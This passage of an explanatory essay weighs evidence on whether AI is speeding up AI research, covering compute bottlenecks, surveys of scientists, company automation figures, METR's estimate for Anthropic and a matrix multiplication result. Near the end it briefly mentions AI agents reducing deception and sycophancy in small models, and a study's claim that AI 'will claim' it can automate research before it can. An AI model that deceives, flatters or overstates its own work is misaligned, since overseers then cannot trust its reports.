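Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in every check. The fifth row is an important exception because its estimate, 0.89, is below the threshold of 1, although it is too close to 1 to tell which side the true value is on.

The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute that year.

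Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the ratio is constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments each company can run never changes in the data, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of a change. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. However, adjusting for the size of a company's models completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if computing power alone were the right measure.

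### Ways around a shortage of experiments

A larger workforce could choose its experiments better. Suppose a company can run 1,000 experiments a year and 50 of them lead to an improvement. If a much larger workforce studied every proposal until it could pick only experiments that would succeed, the company would get 20 times as many improvements from the same chips. This gain could happen only once, because every experiment would then be succeeding. After that, each success would have to become more valuable for progress to keep accelerating. Perfect selection is also unrealistic, since researchers run experiments largely because they can't predict the results.

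Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the computing power for one full-sized test can run 1,000 small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this raises the pace of progress but leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged, unless AI keeps finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small tests are useful but can mislead. A company that compared the transformer with the older LSTM design only in small models would have picked the right one, but it would have underestimated the transformer's advantage at 2017 computing budgets by a factor of about ten, because that advantage grows with scale. Testing at several sizes reveals this trend, but the larger tests require more computing power, and a method that helps only in very large models might show no benefit in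 any of the tests.

The reply with the largest potential effect is that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computation needed for any given level of performance, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at that level. Whitfill and Wu assume that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Under that assumption, the bottleneck disappears for any value of σ, and progress accelerates if λ exceeds β.

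Whitfill and Wu dispute that a new method reduces the computing power needed for large experiments. The method also improves the company's best model, so an experiment that keeps up with that model uses as much computing power as before. Who is right depends on whether lessons from last year's level of performance still apply to this year's models. They probably do for many small improvements, but the saving is much less certain for methods whose benefit grows with scale, which Gundlach and colleagues think produced most of the progress up to 2023.

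### Tasks that only people can do

Human work can also limit research, but AI can remove that limit by learning to do the work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's GATE model of automation. If the share of tasks that only people can do stayed fixed, those tasks would limit progress. But each time that share halves, the ceiling on research effort rises about sixfold.

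Progress can therefore accelerate even though σ is below 1, if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough and becomes efficient enough to supply the labour. Tadepalli estimates both rates from recent trends. AI appears to be taking over tasks about 3.5 times as fast as the model requires, while efficiency is only just at the threshold, with a ratio of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

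The model omits experiment compute by design. It is a good answer to the worry that a few human tasks will hold everything back, but it doesn't address a shortage of chips for experiments, because an AI system can't replace a chip.

### Evidence from working scientists

Scientists outside AI companies already face some of these limits. In September 2026, a team from Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI and putting most of that time back into research. Saving that much time in a 40-hour week would mean doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

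Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

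If AI speeds up ideas more than tests, the backlog of untested ideas should grow. That growth doesn't measure how much faster discovery would be with more laboratory capacity, because some of the waiting ideas may not be worth testing. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the team had not examined the ideas' quality. He suspects that many are worth considering and expects AI to help rank them. The researchers came from online panels, so the survey may include too many frequent AI users. Well over half of the researchers did not report a growing backlog.

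Scientists' use of chatbots follows a similar pattern. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), co-led by Benjamin Jones, analysed 207,000 research sessions. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only 11.5% of Claude sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work.

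The same report uses an economic model to estimate how AI could affect research output. In the model, output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI and rises at most 15- to 16-fold if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. The report presents these results as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

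Robots could relieve part of that shortage. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, that animal experiments are much harder to automate, and that the equipment can be prohibitively expensive. AI should speed up computational fields sooner, because researchers can test ideas on a computer. But Codreanu told Gamble that even these researchers face the cost of large simulations and limited access to computing power.

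## What has happened since AI began doing research

During 2026 AI systems took over a measurable share of the research at the companies that develop them, so models of automated research can now be compared with events. The early reports conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released with the model in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

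### Partial automation at Google and OpenAI

Google also found that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved. The two findings are compatible because "end-to-end" covers the whole path from an idea to a finished model, and the gain from speeding up one step is limited by the share of time that step took (Amdahl's law). If coding took a quarter of the time and AI now does it instantly, the whole process speeds up by a third.

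AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at how long a task, in human working time, agents can complete with 80% reliability. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure OpenAI measured on its own research and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing estimates for the same models reduces the ratios to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

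An 80% success rate is a strict standard, and agents can save time without meeting it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten three-hour tasks, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures by hand. At a 46% success rate, the 30 hours of work would take about 21 hours, a speed-up of 1.4 times. The gain depends on the kind of work, since the same agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

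Spending on agents also counts as research effort. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day. At an illustrative salary of $500,000, that would pay for 11 more researchers. If a company spends this much and speeds up by a factor of 1.4, its measured research productivity still falls.

### Anthropic's figures on AI-led work

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based this estimate on about 15,000 tasks collected from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, which it sorted into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the task was on a scale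 devised by Epoch AI.

Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. More than 90% of it involved at least collaboration between Claude and a person. Anthropic's own model produced these ratings, so the rise since February is probably more reliable than the level.

A share of 26% could not double the pace of research by itself. If that is a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else continued as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the work that people and Claude do together, or from moving staff to whatever still slows research down.

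Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae covered the filing in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

Anthropic's own estimates of its research pace were far lower. In April it estimated that AI had made its research well under twice as fast. Its August risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), said AI had sped up research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

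### Why code volume does not measure progress

In the growth identity, the output of research is the improvement in the technology. Code is an input, like the reagents in a chemistry laboratory, so an AI company can write 45 times as much of it while its models improve at the same rate as before.

OpenAI's November report on its own research, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists lines of code as an output, alongside experiments and a capability index. Engineers produce code, but it is an intermediate product for the company. Anthropic had already cautioned in *When AI builds itself* that an earlier eightfold rise in code was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

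One reason for the overstatement is that AI may use more lines for the same function. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Another reason is that people give AI work they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa (2026), a METR staff member, gives the example of colleagues who redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. METR therefore surveys AI users about speed and value separately, because faster work on tasks that were hardly worth doing adds little.

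Kwa also estimates how much research an eightfold rise in code could represent. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, then on a standard assumption about how coding combines with other work, research output per person rises 2.8-fold (the square root of eight). The company's pace of research rises less because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply a weight of about one-third.

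The table extends the calculation to Anthropic's later figure. The last row assumes that half of the new code is padding.

| Rise in code | Research output per person | Pace of research, labour weight 0.55 | Pace of research, labour weight one-third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 45-fold | 6.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 45-fold, half of it padding | 4.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |

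A large rise in code is thus compatible with a modest rise in the pace of research. But the 45-fold rows are much less reliable than the eightfold one. For the eightfold rise, the result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 as the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work varies from 0.5 to 2, which Kwa attributes to a mathematical coincidence. For the 45-fold rise, Kwa's equations give results from 3.7 to 12. Kwa's central estimate for the eightfold rise is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

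In September 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This figure counts running time, so eight hours on a failed approach count as much as eight hours on a discovery, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that gave the figure, OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such measures.

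Researchers' use of agents grew about tenfold between July and November, according to a LessWrong user's reading of OpenAI's charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026). Code per contributor also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off by November. One would expect this if the supply of computing power limits experiments. Researchers may also be choosing better experiments or running larger ones, which would not show up in a count.

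### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

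The assessment's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| METR's overall judgement | 2 | about 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
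| Anthropic's index, other methods of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 | – |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it is very uncertain about this and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the guess is right and the pace doubled, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. Applying the same share to the 1.4 estimate implies that AI multiplied the pace by about 1.3.

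Larger training runs could have been one of those factors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that an earlier Anthropic model's scores might have jumped because it was trained with an unusually large amount of compute, in which case the jump would be temporary. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured.

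Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Public data are less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could be interpreted as showing a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

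The result surprised some specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's and Google's findings may conflict less than they appear to. Google's finding concerns its own research as a whole, while METR's estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's scores for well-specified tasks. Google might not consider a speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, "significant". Anthropic may also be further along than Google in using AI for research. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, which fits Google's observation that people remain involved.

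### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers models from all developers and does not depend on confidential data. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that the score beat the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record about a week later.

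Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The jump is too small to establish a new trend, because the record rises in steps when developers release models.

The index has sped up before without much help from AI in the research. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability, including this index, had accelerated relative to a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new method can therefore speed up progress for a while, and could also be the cause of an acceleration after AI agents arrived.

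Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version of the index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. This difference may explain why Anthropic's version rises faster. Todd pays more attention to Anthropic's version because coding ability matters more for automating AI research. But a company that concentrates on coding will also improve faster on an index with more coding tasks, even if its research has not become more productive in general.

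All these measures are becoming less reliable as models approach the top scores on existing tests. METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these abilities have become harder to measure.

### The old pattern or a lag

If the index keeps rising by about 14 points a year while companies use many times more AI labour, AI would resemble computer chips, and agents would be the latest addition to a workforce that has to keep growing to sustain steady progress. Research effort at OpenAI had been roughly tripling each year even before agents did much of the work. With steady progress, that means each unit of effort added about a third as many points as the year before.

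The comparison is rough because the index measures more than research output. It also rises when developers train larger models with the same methods. The index's units are also arbitrary, so a constant number of points a year need not mean constant percentage growth.

The idea production function gives a way to judge how long a speed-up should last. Take algorithmic efficiency that triples each year, research effort that also triples, and values of 1 for both duplication (λ) and depletion (β), roughly the earlier estimate for OpenAI. Suppose agents double research effort overnight, after which it goes on tripling yearly as before. The pace of progress doubles at once, but depletion starts to wear the gain away:

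| Time after the jump | Pace relative to the old trend |
|---|---:|
| At once | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 1.2 |

Effort would have to grow ninefold a year, instead of threefold, to keep the pace at double. So if METR is right that Anthropic kept up twice its earlier pace for about a year, a single boost from agents does not explain it well. Useful AI labour must have kept growing very quickly, or something else must have helped. A speed-up of 1.4 times would not require such growth, because it could be what remains of a larger jump.

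The effect of AI labour may also not have appeared yet. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026, and Fable 5.2 came out in November. Training a model can take three months or more, and developers choose many of the methods before training starts. Much of the research behind Fable 5.2 was therefore probably done when agents led little of the work. Bloom and colleagues allowed five years for research to affect crop yields, so a lag of several months would be short by comparison.

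The two explanations predict different things for 2027. If there is a lag, new models should improve faster even if companies stop adding agents, at least until depletion slows progress. If the old pattern holds, the current pace will last only as long as AI labour keeps multiplying. The data so far fit either explanation. They also fit a shortage of compute for experiments, which would leave many of the added agents with nothing useful to test.

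Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't compare it with the evidence that OpenAI's number of experiments has stayed flat.

### Agents that do research on their own

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because they compare people and AI on the same problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

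The problems suited agents well. Each fault had a score, so an agent could tell whether a change had helped. Small models take little compute to train, so an agent could also try many changes. The results are strong evidence that AI can search for solutions once people have decided which problems matter and how to measure them, as they had here.

An earlier Anthropic safety experiment allows a rough cost comparison between AI agents and human researchers. According to gentic.news, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap using 800 compute-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week, which would cost about $20,000 at the illustrative salary of $500,000. The agents' research productivity per dollar was more than four times as high. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because people had already set up the problem and the researchers might have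 closed more of the gap with another week.

Progress within a year was even larger on the narrower task of making training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's best model sped up the code about 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026.

Agents did much worse when they had to find a new idea in AI training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to match a human-developed method for having a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The method had been published too recently for the agents' models to know about it. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

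The test so far covers only one method, and an agent might have found a different idea of equal value on another problem. Still, the contrast with the ten faults is large. Agents working on the faults could make progress through many small changes, whereas matching the published method seems to require an unusual idea and then enough work to make it succeed.

AI models are also getting better at judging what to try next. Anthropic compared the next steps that models and people chose in research sessions, and the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, gentic.news reports. Better choices at each step could greatly reduce the compute used for experiments. The comparison does not show that a model would choose a good research programme, because a person had already decided what each session was about.

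### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Mathematics offers a different test of whether ideas are running out, because people had worked on some of its problems for decades with smaller and smaller results. AI should find little in such a field if there is a real shortage of ideas, but it might find a great deal if the apparent shortage partly reflects where people have looked.

One such problem is how much work it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method needs about n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to split each matrix into four blocks and combine them with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. If the method is applied repeatedly to smaller blocks, doubling n multiplies the work by seven, and the exponent falls from 3 to about 2.807.

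Others then pushed the exponent lower. The table gives selected records.

| Year | Exponent | Fall since the row above | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before 1969 | 3 | – | 8-fold |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 0.193 | 7-fold |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.285 | 5.74-fold |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.147 | 5.19-fold |
| 2014 | 2.3729 | 0.0026 | 5.18-fold |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 0.0015 | 5.17-fold |
| 2026 | 2.25 | 0.121 | 4.76-fold |

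Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the matrix multiplication exponent by 0.004. For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, that reduces the work by about 6%. In 2024, an economist would have seen this record as an extreme case of falling research productivity.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25. This reduction was about 29 times as large as all the progress of the previous 34 years, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs by computer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026) describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and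 Not 2*.

The long stall was therefore a poor guide to how much remained to find. Most of the gains after 1990 came from more careful analysis of one construction from the late 1980s, and further improvement was still possible even as that line of work was running out. Where people have concentrated on one approach, as Lu and colleagues argue that computer scientists have done since the Transformer, estimates of β from human research may likewise reflect the limits of that approach rather than those of the field.

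November's proof also shows how progress can end. In the idea production function, more effort always produces some further improvement, however high β is. But the best possible exponent here is exactly 9/4, so more research could not lower it. Researchers could still look for methods with smaller constant factors, which matter in practice. Strassen's method is practical for large matrices, but the methods behind the records from 1990 to 2024 were useless for matrices of any realistic size, despite their lower exponents.

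Davidson and Houlden's model includes a limit of this kind for AI software, but they had to guess its value. For matrix multiplication, nobody knew the limit until AI reached it. In 2024 the exponent was still 0.121 above the limit. That left far more room for improvement than the recent trend suggested, but less than the 0.371 that researchers hoping for an exponent of 2 had in mind.

The case shows that a stalled field can contain a large undiscovered improvement, but one success doesn't show how many stalled fields do. Measuring AI's research productivity in mathematics would require a count of the problems AI attempted without result and the computing power it used on all of them.

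### When ideas are no longer scarce

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in October 2026 that AI ends the scarcity of ideas. If he is right, growth would no longer depend on having enough people to think of improvements, the central constraint in Jones's growth model. The matrix multiplication case supports him for a field where researchers had come to focus on one approach. The 15% result in AI training counts against him, at least for the models available in October.

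His argument is strongest where ideas are easy to check. A program can verify a formal proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. A company can therefore have AI attempt a proof thousands of times and keep the attempt that works. Most research has no such test. A proposed drug needs trials in patients, a new wheat variety needs several seasons in the field, and a new training method that works in small models may fail in larger ones.

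Suppose AI proposes 10,000 drug candidates a year and a company can run trials on ten. Doubling the number of proposals helps only if it improves the ten the company selects, because the number of trials still limits the evidence about which drugs work. The backlog of untested hypotheses that many scientists described to Codreanu and colleagues fits this pattern.

AI can reduce the work of checking ideas as well as the work of producing them, by writing formal proofs, ranking candidates and looking for errors in code. The reduction will differ between fields; software, for example, is easier to check than medicine. But The Decoder reports that even at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, human review of that code has become the bottleneck.
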